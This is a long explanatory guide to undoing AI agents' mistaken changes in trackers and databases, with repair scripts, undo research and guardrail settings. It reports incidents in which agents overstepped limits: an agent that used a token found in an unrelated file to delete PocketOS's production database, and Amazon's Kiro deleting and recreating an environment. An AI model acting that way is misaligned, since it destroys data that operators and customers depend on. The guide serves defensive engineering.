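On 24 April 2026, an AI agent running in the code editor Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud company Railway. It found a token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with one API request, which took nine seconds.

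Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote the next day that the volume's backups had been deleted with it, and that the latest copy he could use was three months old. He restored that copy, but it left the rental companies with no record of recent bookings while customers were already arriving to collect cars. He helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment records at Stripe, a payment company. Restoring one system to an earlier state can also make its records inconsistent with those of every system connected to it. Stripe was still billing customers who had joined in the previous three months, but their accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

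More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered it. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restore took 30 minutes, but that figure counts from when Cooper got directly involved. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

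Crane's and Railway's accounts of whether the backups were gone can both be true, since Crane had no backup he could reach while Railway still had one. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another location. It isn't entirely clear whether Railway used a disaster backup or a hidden copy of the customer's own backups.

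It is also unclear how complete the recovery was. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reported only that Railway had recovered "a more recent backup". A backup taken hours before the deletion would leave a small gap. PocketOS would also have had to combine the recovered data with any bookings its customers entered over the weekend, a step these reports don't describe.

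Other Railway customers can't count on the same rescue. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended this window to the API. This approach is called soft deletion, in which the system first hides the data and erases it later. After its own outage, Atlassian had promised to adopt soft deletion everywhere.

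Soft deletion of volumes doesn't help with mistakes inside a working database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had wiped out a set of tables with a database command and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. According to the answer pinned as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not a valid command inside a running database. A wrongly closed ticket is like the dropped tables, because the tracker still works, the agent had permission to close the ticket, and the provider may see nothing to repair.

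Where a restore is necessary, loading the backup alongside the live system is safer than overwriting it. Railway's *Backups* describes a restore that attaches the backup as a new volume and keeps the old one in the project. For MySQL databases, Railway can also create a new database from a chosen moment in the past seven days without changing the original. With both versions available, a team can copy only the data it needs into the live system.

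### Which repair to try first

For most mistaken cleanups in a tracker, the first row of this table applies.

| Situation | Try first | Check before starting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closed or edited tickets, and their histories are complete | Old values from the histories, applied by reopening or editing the tickets | Later changes to the same fields, and rules that might email customers |
| The tickets exist, but their histories have gaps | A backup loaded into a separate system, as a source of old values | How old the backup is |
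| The agent deleted single tickets | A recycle-bin app, if someone turned it on beforehand; otherwise a backup loaded into an empty site | Whether the tickets will get new numbers |
| The agent deleted a whole Jira project | Jira's trash | Whether the project is still there |
| The whole database or site is gone | The provider's delayed deletion or hidden backups, then the newest backup the team has | Whether connected systems will still match the restored data |
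| Almost everything since the cleanup is wrong, and few people have worked in the system | A restore of the whole system | Whether the team has exported the work it wants to keep |

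## Reversing the changes without losing later work

Maya's team has decided to return the 510 wrongly closed tickets to their old statuses. Colleagues have kept working on some of these tickets since the cleanup, and writing the old values straight back would overwrite their decisions. Before restoring anything, the script has to compare three values for every field the agent changed.

### The three-value rule

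Let *b* be the value before the agent's change, *a* the value the agent set and *c* the current value. The item history supplies *b* and *a*, and the script reads *c* from the ticket just before it writes anything.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| *c* = *a*, and nobody has set the field since | Restore *b* |
| *c* = *b* | Nothing |
| Anything else | Send the ticket to a person |

WEB-518 was "In progress" before the agent closed it. It is still closed, and its history has no later status change, so the script can set it back to "In progress". Git makes a similar line-by-line comparison when a programmer reverses an old code change and keeps the newer ones.

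The condition "and nobody has set the field since" is easy to leave out. Suppose the agent closes WEB-233 at 14:05. At 15:20 a colleague reopens it, finds that last month's release fixed the bug, and closes it again at 15:40. The status is the same one the agent set, but a person has chosen it. A script that checked only current values would reopen the ticket. The history shows two later status changes, so the rule sends WEB-233 to a person.

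A colleague who agrees with a closure may leave the status unchanged and write "Yes, this can stay closed" in a comment, which does not appear in the status history. Someone should therefore skim the comments posted since the cleanup before starting the repair. The browser version that a colleague added to WEB-518 does not confirm the closure, so it is no reason to keep that ticket closed.

Some fields need extra care:

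- If the agent changed a field several times, *b* is the value before its first change and *a* is the value after its last. If a person changed the field in between, a person should decide.
- For a list such as labels, the rule applies to each item. If the agent added "stale" and a colleague later added "customer-waiting", the script removes only "stale".
- Closing a ticket often sets both its status and its resolution, the field that gives the outcome, such as "Done". If either needs a decision, the script should leave both alone.
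- If a colleague has added a sentence to a description that the agent rewrote, *c* matches neither *a* nor *b*, and someone has to combine the texts.

### Applying the rule to 510 tickets

In Maya's project, the rule sorts the wrong closures as follows:

| Current state of the ticket | Tickets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still closed, with no later status change | 440 | The script restores the old status |
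| Already back in its old status | 30 | No change |
| Reopened, but in a different status | 25 | A person decides |
| Reopened and then closed again | 15 | A person decides |

Without the history check, the script would restore 455 tickets and reverse 15 deliberate closures.

For each of the 40 tickets that need a decision, the team should show all three values to whoever last changed the status. Someone who moved a ticket to "To do" may not have known that it used to be "Blocked". If that person doesn't reply within a day or two, the team should keep the current value, since it reflects the latest human decision.

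Restoring whole tickets would do more damage. Of the 150 tickets whose priority the second agent changed, 80 are among the 510 wrong closures. Returning these 80 tickets to their state before the cleanup would correct their statuses but erase their good priority changes. For example, WEB-518 would be "In Progress" again, but its priority would drop from High to Medium. The three-value rule avoids this because the script edits only the fields that the first agent changed.

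### Rewinding and replaying an email server

The rule treats each field separately, but later work can depend on a mistake in ways that no single field shows. Researchers have built systems that undo a mistake and then redo the later work.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built one for an email server, to help its operator recover from errors such as a badly configured spam filter. A proxy, a program that sits between the server and its users, recorded incoming mail and users' requests. It recorded what each user had asked for, such as "delete this message", instead of what the server did in response, because a faulty server might have done the wrong thing. Recovery took three steps:

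1. **Rewind:** the operator returns the entire server to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair:** the operator fixes the cause, such as the filter's settings.
3. **Replay:** the system carries out the recorded requests again on the repaired server, which brings back new mail and users' own changes.

Replay can alter something that a user has already seen and acted on. Suppose a user deleted a message after reading it, and the repaired server now produces different text for that message. The user's reason for deleting it may no longer apply, so the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide whether to delete it again. When a message that someone has seen changes or disappears, the system puts an explanation in the mailbox.

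In a test with 10,000 simulated users at peak load, the rewind took almost ten minutes. Requests were replayed about 1.3 times as fast as they had originally arrived, so half an hour of work would take about 23 minutes to replay. The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB a day per 1,000 users.

The design has to rewind the whole server, even for a small mistake. Users can read their mail during the recovery but can't change anything, and new messages have to wait. Brown and Patterson measured speed and storage but had not yet tested whether the system helped real operators.

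### Retro and selective re-execution

In 2010, Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, presented Retro, which rewinds only the affected parts of a computer. They designed it for break-ins on a single Linux machine. Retro records which programs read and wrote which files, and in what order. After an administrator identifies the first bad action, Retro works through these steps:

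1. It returns the files that the action changed to an earlier version.
2. It replaces the action with a harmless one, such as writing nothing to the file.
3. It repeats later legitimate changes to those files.
4. It checks each later action that used the files as input. If the input is the same as before, Retro skips the action. Otherwise, Retro runs it again.
5. It does the same for anything that the repeated actions change.

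In the paper's main example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, who logs in and works. Removing Eve's account changes the file but not Alice's entry. Retro looks up Alice's entry again, gets the same result and leaves the rest of her session alone.

Retro skips actions whose inputs have not changed. In one attack that Kim and colleagues recorded on a decoy computer, it had to repair 1 process (a running program) and 4 files. Without this check, it would have had to repair 430 processes and 274 files.

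Retro repaired all ten test scenarios. Six needed no human input, two needed confirmation that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two required people to redo some work by hand. In one of the last two, every user's session since the attack depended on a tampered login program. Kim and colleagues concede that repeating all those sessions would be impractical on a real system.

Depending on the workload, Retro's recording also increased running time by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. Retro can't reverse an action once it has deleted the relevant logs to free up space.

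### Warp and shared web applications

A tracker is a web application with a shared database, and the closest research system to it is Warp, described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011). Warp keeps every past version of each database row, along with the times when that version was valid, so it can roll back one wiki page and leave the others as they are. It then repeats the affected requests and checks whether later database queries would have returned different results.

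Warp was mainly a defence against attacks, but it can also undo an administrator's mistake. In one test on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, an administrator accidentally gave a user extra rights, and that user edited pages they should not have been able to edit. Warp cancelled the grant and the edits that depended on it, and kept everyone else's work. To do this, it repeated 13 of 1,000 page visits in about 11 seconds with 100 users, and 11 of 50,000 visits in about 42 seconds with 5,000 users.

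When Warp can't repeat a user's action, for example because the page no longer exists, it saves the conflict for that user's next login and continues with the other repairs. Of six test scenarios, four caused no conflicts, one caused a conflict for three users, and one caused a conflict for a single user.

Warp repeats few visits only when the mistake has limited effects. In two of the scenarios, it had to repeat almost everything, and the repair took nine to ten times as long as the original work. During normal operation, recording reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24% to 27%.

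If an attacker steals a password and acts as the user, repairing the software flaw doesn't show which of the account's actions were the attacker's. Chandra and colleagues point out that the user would have to identify their own browser before Warp could undo the attacker's changes. An agent that shares Maya's account creates the same difficulty, so her team would have to identify the agent's changes before even a system like Warp could undo them.

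### Aire and connected services

A mistake can also spread from one service to another. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) addresses this problem with Aire, a system that passes repairs between connected web services even if some are temporarily unavailable. Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, including one modelled on a flaw in Facebook's use of OAuth. On Askbot, a question-and-answer application, it used 19% to 30% more processor time and stored 6 to 9 KB per request.

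Aire would suit a mistaken ticket closure that spreads from a tracker to a customer database, but developers first have to adapt each application to work with it. If only the tracker had been adapted, Aire couldn't repair a copy of the closure in a sales system.

*Rectify* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2017) describes a system that works without changes to the application. It uses machine learning to match the requests an application receives to the resulting database statements. In tests on WordPress, LimeSurvey and MediaWiki, it removed the effects of malicious requests and preserved valid data. But it has to run alongside the application, with access to both the requests and the database.

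### What carries over to a hosted tracker

A company that uses Jira Cloud or Linear can't install Retro or Warp on the provider's servers, rewind the provider's database or replay last week's requests. Running the second agent again wouldn't reliably reproduce its work, because its model might choose different tickets or priorities. The practical option is to leave the second agent's 150 changes in place.

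Several ideas from these systems still work through a tracker's ordinary functions:

| Idea | Research example | Equivalent in a hosted tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Restore only what the mistake changed | Warp rolls back single database rows | Write back single fields from the item history |
| Find later work that relied on the mistake | Retro checks whether an action's input has changed | Read later changes and comments, and ask the people involved |
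| Don't let conflicts hold up the repair | Warp saves them for the user's next login | Restore the 440 tickets while people decide on the 40 |
| Explain changes to what people have seen | Brown and Patterson's system leaves a message in the mailbox | Add a note to the ticket |

The tracker version is weakest at finding dependent work. When a colleague opened WEB-702 because WEB-518 was closed, the tracker recorded the new ticket but not its connection to WEB-518. The team should therefore search manually for tickets created after the cleanup that resemble the closed ones.

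Restoring old values from the history works in practice. *Undoing an unwanted automated bulk edit* (Pitten, 2021) describes a Jira automation rule that was meant to fill in the description of each new ticket but also matched existing tickets and replaced their descriptions. Pitten took the list of affected tickets from a burst of several hundred Slack messages, fetched each ticket's history through Jira's API, and used a short JavaScript program to put the old descriptions back. He reported the repair the day after asking for help. His account doesn't mention a check for later edits, but such a check matters less when the owner notices a mistake almost immediately.

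Links between tickets need a separate plan. In *Undo Recent Bulk Edit*, Kim (2023) asked how to reverse a bulk edit that had changed fields and removed links. An experienced Jira user suggested repairing each ticket by hand from its history.

### The repair script

The pseudocode below handles one status change at a time. Its input is the team's list of 510 wrong closures, because a new search of the tracker might also return Maya's 14 closures.

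```
for each closure in wrong_closures:
    if the log lists this ticket as "restored":
        continue with the next closure
    if the log lists it as "started" but not "restored":
        add it to the review list
        continue with the next closure

    b = status before the agent's change
    a = status the agent set
    c = current status
    later = status changes since the agent's change

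    if c == b:
        log "no change needed"
    else if c == a and later is empty:
        route = permitted moves from c to b
        if there is no route:
            add the ticket to the review list
        else if dry_run:
            log "would restore"
        else:
            log "started"
            follow the route, with notifications off
            restore the old resolution, or clear it if it was empty
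            add the repair label and a note
            read the ticket again
            if status and resolution are correct:
                log "restored"
            else:
                add the ticket to the review list
            pause
    else:
        add the ticket to the review list
```

The log makes it safe to restart the script after a crash, because the next run skips every ticket already restored. The script repairs tickets one at a time, so a crash leaves at most one half-finished, and that ticket goes to a person. If a reply from the tracker gets lost, the script should likewise stop repairing that ticket and pass it to a person instead of sending the request again.

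A colleague could still change a ticket after the script reads it but before the script updates it. If the API offers a version check, the script should use it. Otherwise, the team can run the repair in the evening, when fewer people are at work.

The script should run under its own account, named something like "Cleanup repair". If it used Maya's account, it would add hundreds of entries to the histories under her name, and the next investigator would have to separate those too.

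### Running the repair

The script should first run with `dry_run` switched on, so that it lists what it would do without changing anything. Maya's team should see about 440 restorations, 30 tickets that need no change and 40 for review. Seeing 455 restorations would suggest that the history check isn't working. Someone should also open 20 of the listed tickets and compare them with the plan. The real run has to read every ticket again, because colleagues may have changed some since the dry run.

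The team should first repair about ten tickets from different projects, covering every workflow, ticket type and old status involved. Ten similar tickets may not reveal a problem, just as Atlassian's trial deletion on 30 sites in 2022 did not. The team should then check the repaired tickets in the tracker, on a project board and in any connected system before continuing with a batch of 50 and then the rest.

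The repair script should suppress emails if the API allows it, as Pitten's did. The automation rules that the team suspended in the first hour should stay off, along with any rule that reacts to a reopened ticket. Chat messages may have a separate setting. Pitten had disabled notifications in his original automation rule, but Slack still received hundreds of messages.

**Repairs should follow the permitted workflow moves.** If a workflow doesn't allow a ticket to return directly to its old status, the ticket may have to pass through "To do" first. Each step adds a line to the history and can trigger rules. *How to Bulk Revert Status Changes in Jira Data Center (Step-by-Step)*, an article promoting a commercial undo app, lists three common obstacles on Jira's self-hosted version: tickets with different workflows, old statuses that are no longer available, and extra changes made by automation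 during the original move. If there is no route back, an administrator can temporarily add one that only the repair account may use.

**Resolution field.** Jira treats a ticket as resolved whenever its resolution field has a value, even if its status is "In progress". A reopened ticket that still has the resolution "Done" can therefore be missing from lists of unresolved work. A reader commenting on the same article asked whether the app's bulk revert also cleared this field. The vendor replied that the app moves changes back by one step and that Jira's own bulk-change screen can clear fields, but didn't say directly whether the revert clears the resolution. Teams should test any revert tool on one ticket to see whether it does.

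The repair script should stay within the tracker's rate limit, which restricts how many requests a program can send in a given period. If each repair takes six requests, 440 tickets need 2,640. At one ticket every three seconds, the run takes 22 minutes, which is worth the wait because someone can stop it early. If the tracker rejects a request because of the limit, the script should wait for the time given in the reply before retrying.

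**Label every repaired ticket.** A label such as `agent-repair-2026-10` lets anyone find the affected tickets later and exclude them from reports. It also helps with monitoring. In Jira, this search lists repaired tickets that have closed again:

`labels = "agent-repair-2026-10" AND status = Closed`

Some of those closures will be legitimate. Dozens within an hour would suggest that a rule or an agent is repeating the cleanup.

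### Checking the result

The script's own count of successes isn't enough, because an error in its logic could affect the count as well. The team should make a new export and compare it with the one from just before the repair:

| What to check | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Tickets the script returned to their old status | 440 |
| Tickets that colleagues had already reopened, unchanged | 30 |
| Tickets with a recorded human decision | 40 |
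| Maya's own closures, still closed | 14 |
| The agent's correct closures, still closed | 90 |
| The second agent's priority changes, still in place | 150 |

The numbers may differ slightly because people keep working, but a colleague's change in the item history should explain each difference. Apart from those changes, the 440 restored tickets should differ from the earlier export only in their status, resolution, label and note.

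An export can't show some problems, such as a ticket that has the right status but is missing from its board, or an unwanted email sent to a customer. A reviewer can check for these in a random sample of 60 restored tickets. If none has a problem, then by a common rule of thumb the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, or 5%. Up to 22 of the 440 tickets could still have a problem, so the team should keep someone available to take reports.

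The team should re-enable the suspended rules one at a time, pausing after each to see whether it changes any repaired tickets. They should check the tickets again the next day, after overnight jobs have run.

The repair also counts as an update, so a ticket that nobody had touched for 170 days now looks active. Anyone planning another cleanup should use the last activity dates from the team's first export instead of the current ones.

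### Correcting the record by adding to it

The history of WEB-518 will show that "Maya" closed it and that "Cleanup repair" reopened it. Both entries should stay. Deleting the first, even if the tracker allowed it, would leave a reopening with no closure before it and remove evidence that the team may need later.

The internal note about the agent's closure should also cover the repair. For WEB-518 it could add: "The repair script returned this ticket to 'In progress' on 6 October. The priority change to High was intended and is still in place." Each of the 90 correctly closed tickets should also get a note saying that an agent closed it and a person later confirmed the decision. Any rule that reopens closed tickets when they receive a comment has to stay off until the team has added these notes.

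If the agent posted a misleading comment, such as "No activity, closing as stale" on a ticket with recent work, replying with a correction is better than deleting it. Colleagues may already have answered the comment, and their answers would make no sense without it. If a comment exposes private information, however, the team should remove it from view, save a copy with restricted access, and note who removed it and why.

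The repair log should be kept with the other saved evidence and list each ticket and field, the three values, the action, the time and anyone who made a decision. The log lets the team reverse a mistaken repair, just as Brown and Patterson's system took a fresh snapshot before each rewind so that an operator could reverse the rewind. If the team later learns that 12 of its 440 restorations were wrong, it can apply the three-value rule to those 12, with "Closed" as *b* and the restored status as *a*, and leave alone any ticket that someone has worked on since.

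## Limiting, labelling and making reversible what agents do

Maya's agent worked for ten minutes, and her team then spent days identifying its changes, reviewing them and repairing the mistakes. A few settings chosen beforehand would have prevented most of the wrong closures and made the rest easier to find. Each setting requires money, time or someone's attention.

| Setting | What it would have changed | Cost |
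|---|---|---|
| Separate agent account | The history would have shown Maya's 14 closures apart from her agents' 750 changes | Another account to pay for and manage |
| Run ID on every change | The team could have told her two agents apart | An extra label or field on each ticket |
| Narrow permissions | The token that PocketOS's agent found could not have deleted a volume | Setup time, and jobs that fail for lack of access |
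| Preview of what will change | Grigorev could have seen his course platform on the list | Someone has to read it |
| Cap per run | Maya's agent would have closed 25 tickets instead of 600 | Large, legitimate jobs take many runs |
| Approval above a threshold | Yue's agent would have had to wait, even after losing her instruction | Delays, and approvals that nobody thinks about |
| Delayed or soft deletion | PocketOS could have restored its own data | Storage, and slower removal of private data |

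### A separate account and a run ID

Anthropic's *Connect Linear* shows how an administrator can set up a separate account for Claude Tag, the version of Claude that a team shares. Claude Tag was still in public beta in July 2026. The administrator creates an API key from a dedicated Linear seat, so that Claude's activity appears under that seat in the audit log. When creating the key, they can restrict it to certain Linear teams, a limit they can set only in Linear.

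The software around the model adds the key to each outgoing request, so the model never receives it. The agent therefore can't copy the key into a script, but it can still use another token it finds in a file, as PocketOS's agent did.

A dedicated seat for the agent usually means paying for one more user. It also gives up the safety advantage of limiting the agent to what the person using it can do.

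The simplest run ID is a label such as `agent-run-1005-a`. The agent's software, rather than the model, should add it in the same request as the change, because a model may omit or alter it. With this label, Maya's team could have found all 600 tickets in one search instead of matching closures to tool calls.

Labels have some drawbacks. A label doesn't show which field changed, so investigators still need the item history. Anyone can remove a label, and deleting a ticket deletes its label too. The agent's software should therefore also keep the ID in its own log. Old labels pile up, and removing them is another bulk change that may trigger automation rules. A custom field is tidier, but it shows only the latest run.

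### What permissions can and can't prevent

Atlassian argues in its guide to guardrails that telling an agent how to behave isn't a real safeguard, because the agent can forget or misread the instruction. The system the agent works in should make the unwanted action impossible, and Yue's inbox is a good example of why.

In Jira, permission schemes and project roles determine what an account may do in a project, and issue security limits which tickets it can see. For finer control, a workflow condition can stop an account from making a particular move, and a validator can block the move if the ticket isn't ready. An administrator in Maya's project could let the agent's account move tickets to "Closed" from "To do", but not from "In progress". That would have stopped the agent from closing WEB-518, but not from closing a live ticket in "To do".

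These limits work properly only if the agent has its own account. If it uses Maya's account, a rule that stops the agent from closing tickets in progress also stops her.

Narrow permissions also take time to maintain, because every new job may need an exception. If getting an exception is too slow, people may give the agent a personal token instead, which bypasses the narrow permissions. Permissions also usually restrict only what an agent can do and where, so an agent allowed to close tickets in one project can still close too many or the wrong ones.

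### Previews, caps and approval thresholds

A useful preview lists each ticket's key, title, status, assignee and last comment from a person, with the riskiest tickets first. It should begin with totals, because Maya might not read 600 lines but would probably notice "212 of these tickets are in progress".

The software must then change only the tickets on the approved list. If Maya instead approves a search such as "no update in 90 days", the results may differ by the time the agent runs it. The software should save the ticket keys, refuse to change any others, and skip tickets that someone has edited since the preview.

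A cap limits the damage when nobody reads the preview. With a cap of 25 and the same error rate, Maya's agent would have closed about 21 tickets wrongly instead of 510. Three details matter:

- The cap has to count tickets, not tool calls, because one bulk call can change hundreds of tickets.
- It should also apply per day. Otherwise a scheduled agent can simply start another run.
- It has to sit in the tracker, or in a connector that the agent can't bypass.

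With a cap of 25 tickets a day, a genuine cleanup of 600 tickets would take 24 days. A team can shorten this by raising the cap after each batch that passes a random check, for example from 25 to 100 and then to 475. A cap doesn't help when a single action, such as deleting a database, does all the damage.

An approval threshold lets small jobs run and holds large ones until a person approves them. If the threshold is ten tickets, the software should count tickets across the whole run, or an agent could close 600 tickets in 60 batches of ten without asking for approval.

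### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts may stop reading them, as the 93% approval rate in Claude Code suggests. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. This suggests that distrust alone doesn't ensure that people check, although SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code, and reviewing code isn't the same as approving ticket changes.

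Atlassian recommends matching the control to the risk, so that low-risk work runs without approval, medium-risk work sends someone a notification, and high-risk or irreversible work waits for a person to approve it. Suppose an agent makes 400 changes a day, 8 of them risky. A reviewer who spends five seconds on every change needs 33 minutes and learns very little. If the reviewer checks only the risky changes, they can spend four minutes on each and finish in 32 minutes.

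The other 392 changes then go through unread, so someone should check a random sample of them every week. A team can also test whether its reviewers still read the previews by adding a few tickets that obviously need to stay open, with the software set to leave them open even if the reviewer approves.

### Delayed closing and soft deletion

An agent can label a ticket "proposed for closing" instead of closing it, and a simple rule can close it a week later unless someone objects. This gives the assignee time to notice, but the tracker stays cluttered for another week. The delay helps only if somebody is watching the ticket. Next.js's old inactivity rule had a grace period and still closed reports that the maintainers should have kept.

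For deletions, the recovery period should be longer than people usually take to notice a mistake. A 48-hour period that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. A longer period uses more storage and keeps private data for longer, which can be a problem if a customer has asked the company to erase it. The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to empty the trash.

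### Who was at fault in the Kiro outage

Teams choosing among these settings often disagree about whether a failure came from the model, the permissions or the operator. The best-known public dispute is over a December 2025 outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

The Financial Times first reported the incident on 19 February 2026. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

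Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected, in one of 39 regions, only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. In Amazon's view, any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes Amazon as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers hadn't needed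 it. On this account the two-person rule hadn't applied, although *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes the agent as bypassing it.

TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon.

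The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment if its role had been narrower. A second engineer who read the plan would probably have stopped the deletion. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the excessive permissions might have gone unnoticed for months.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer asked to fix a bug may be much less likely than an agent to delete the whole environment. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published statements don't give the rate of mistakes with or without them. Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to blame the permissions, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

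It makes sense for an organisation that uses agents to fix the permissions and the approval rule first, whoever was at fault, because it controls both. Amazon did this when it made peer review mandatory for production access. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer quoted by TechTarget, goes further, saying engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. The choice of agent still matters, because in Qu and colleagues' tests the same model went out of scope far more often in one agent program than in another.

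### How Next.js closed 1,462 issues

In August 2026, the maintainers of Next.js carried out a cleanup much like the one Maya wanted, but their agent researched the issues and people decided which to close. The project had 2,244 open issues on 10 August and received about 36 new ones a week.

The agent, called closability, runs on a framework from Vercel, the company behind Next.js. Hernanz describes its work on each issue:

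1. It reads the discussion and checks which versions Next.js still supports.
2. It searches related issues, code changes, releases and documentation.
3. If necessary, it tries to reproduce the bug on the reported version, the latest stable release and the newest test version.
4. It looks for evidence against its first conclusion.

Each investigation takes place in a fresh sandbox. The agent returns a confidence score, a main reason for closing, a short summary and links to its evidence. A high score requires strong current evidence and nothing credible against it, so failing to reproduce a bug isn't enough. Outside the sandbox, the agent can only read, so it can't comment, close an issue or change code. The team also told it to ignore any instructions it finds in issues, since anyone can write an issue.

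An investigation took 30 minutes on average, and the full backlog would have needed roughly 1,100 hours of agent time. The team gradually increased the number of simultaneous sessions to 200. The results went into a list called the Close Queue, where maintainers read the evidence for each one. By 4 September, the repository had 995 open issues, even though 218 new ones had arrived.

| Reason for closing | Issues | Share |
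|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

The 1,462 closures include some that maintainers made outside this review.

Before starting, the team set up a way to reopen closed issues. When a maintainer closes an eligible issue, a program comments that people have 14 days to ask for it to be reopened by replying with "Reopen:" and a reason. The program automatically reopens the issue if the person asking had opened it or commented on it before it closed. After 14 days, they have to file a new issue.

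This arrangement was much safer than Maya's because if closability misjudged an issue, it only added a bad recommendation to a queue. The main weakness is that in most reviews, the reviewer just read the agent's summary and checked the sources it had gathered. A reviewer can catch a source that doesn't support the summary this way, but may miss evidence the agent never found.

The method also suits bug reports better than some other tickets. A maintainer can check whether a fix is in the code, but it is harder to tell whether a customer still cares about an old complaint without asking them.

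### What three reopened issues can show

By 4 September, people had reopened 3 of the 1,462 issues. Hernanz takes this as a sign that the team got most of the decisions right. That may well be true, but the low reopening rate is weak evidence for it.

Anything closed after 21 August was still within its 14 days on 4 September, so more requests could have followed. More importantly, a mistaken closure is counted only if someone notices it, still cares and replies. Someone who reported a bug three years ago may have changed jobs or found a workaround, even if the bug still affects other people.

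The number of reopened issues is roughly the number of mistakes multiplied by the share of mistakes that someone reports. Nobody has measured that share, and the error rate depends heavily on it:

| Share of mistakes that lead to a reopening | Mistakes implied by 3 reopenings | Share of 1,462 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 30 | 2% |
| 2% | 150 | 10% |

These estimates are also rough because a count as small as 3 can vary by chance, and someone can reopen an issue that the maintainers were right to close.

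A random sample would be better evidence. Maintainers could research 60 closed issues without looking at the agent's summaries. At half an hour each, this would take 30 hours.

### Closing without a maintainer

After the main cleanup, the team began letting agents close the clearest cases. Every Monday, closability researches up to 100 open issues that have been inactive for at least 30 days, starting with those it has never reviewed. If someone later comments on an issue, the software discards the saved research.

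When an issue scores 80 or more, a second agent looks for reasons to keep it open. If both agents recommend closing it, the second one chooses the reason for closing it and writes a comment. A separate program then posts the comment and closes the issue. The limit is 25 issues a week for now, and people can ask for an issue to be reopened.

The second agent helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each agent wrongly recommends closing 10% of live issues. If their mistakes are independent, both will recommend closing 1% of live issues. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure is 10% and the second agent adds nothing. Two agents that use the same model and search results will probably fall somewhere in between. Even if every automatic closure in a week were wrong, the team would have only 25 issues to reopen.

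### Planarian's undo log

Next.js limits the damage by restricting what its agents can write. Researchers are also working on agents that can write freely and reverse their changes later. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, place a proxy between the agent and the remote service it uses. When the agent sends a request to change a database, the proxy takes these steps:

1. It checks whether it knows how to reverse the request, and refuses the request if it doesn't.
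2. It copies the rows that the request would change or delete.
3. It runs the request.
4. It records which rows the request affected, so that it can later remove any new ones.
5. It writes a compensating action to an undo log.

Steps 2 to 4 run as one transaction, so the database can't change without the proxy saving the old values. To undo changes, the proxy applies the compensating actions in reverse order, as in a saga. Planarian also saves the agent's local files and running programs. Otherwise, a rollback might leave the agent with a report describing database changes that no longer exist.

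Guo and colleagues tested the remote part on 50 database tasks. They recorded an agent's requests, then replayed them with and without Planarian, saving the state after every request and rolling back at the end. Each exchange with the database took 1.3 times as long with Planarian, but the total time rose by only 3% because the agent spent far more time waiting for its model.

This is a small overhead for an undo log. However, the remote part handles only SQL, a database language, so a tracker would need its own version with a way to reverse each type of change. The tests measured speed and did not check whether people could recover from a real incident.

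The biggest obstacle for a ticketing team is that Planarian assumes nobody else changes the data the agent works on. People constantly change the tickets an agent is working on, so a version for trackers would also need the three-value rule from Maya's repair script.

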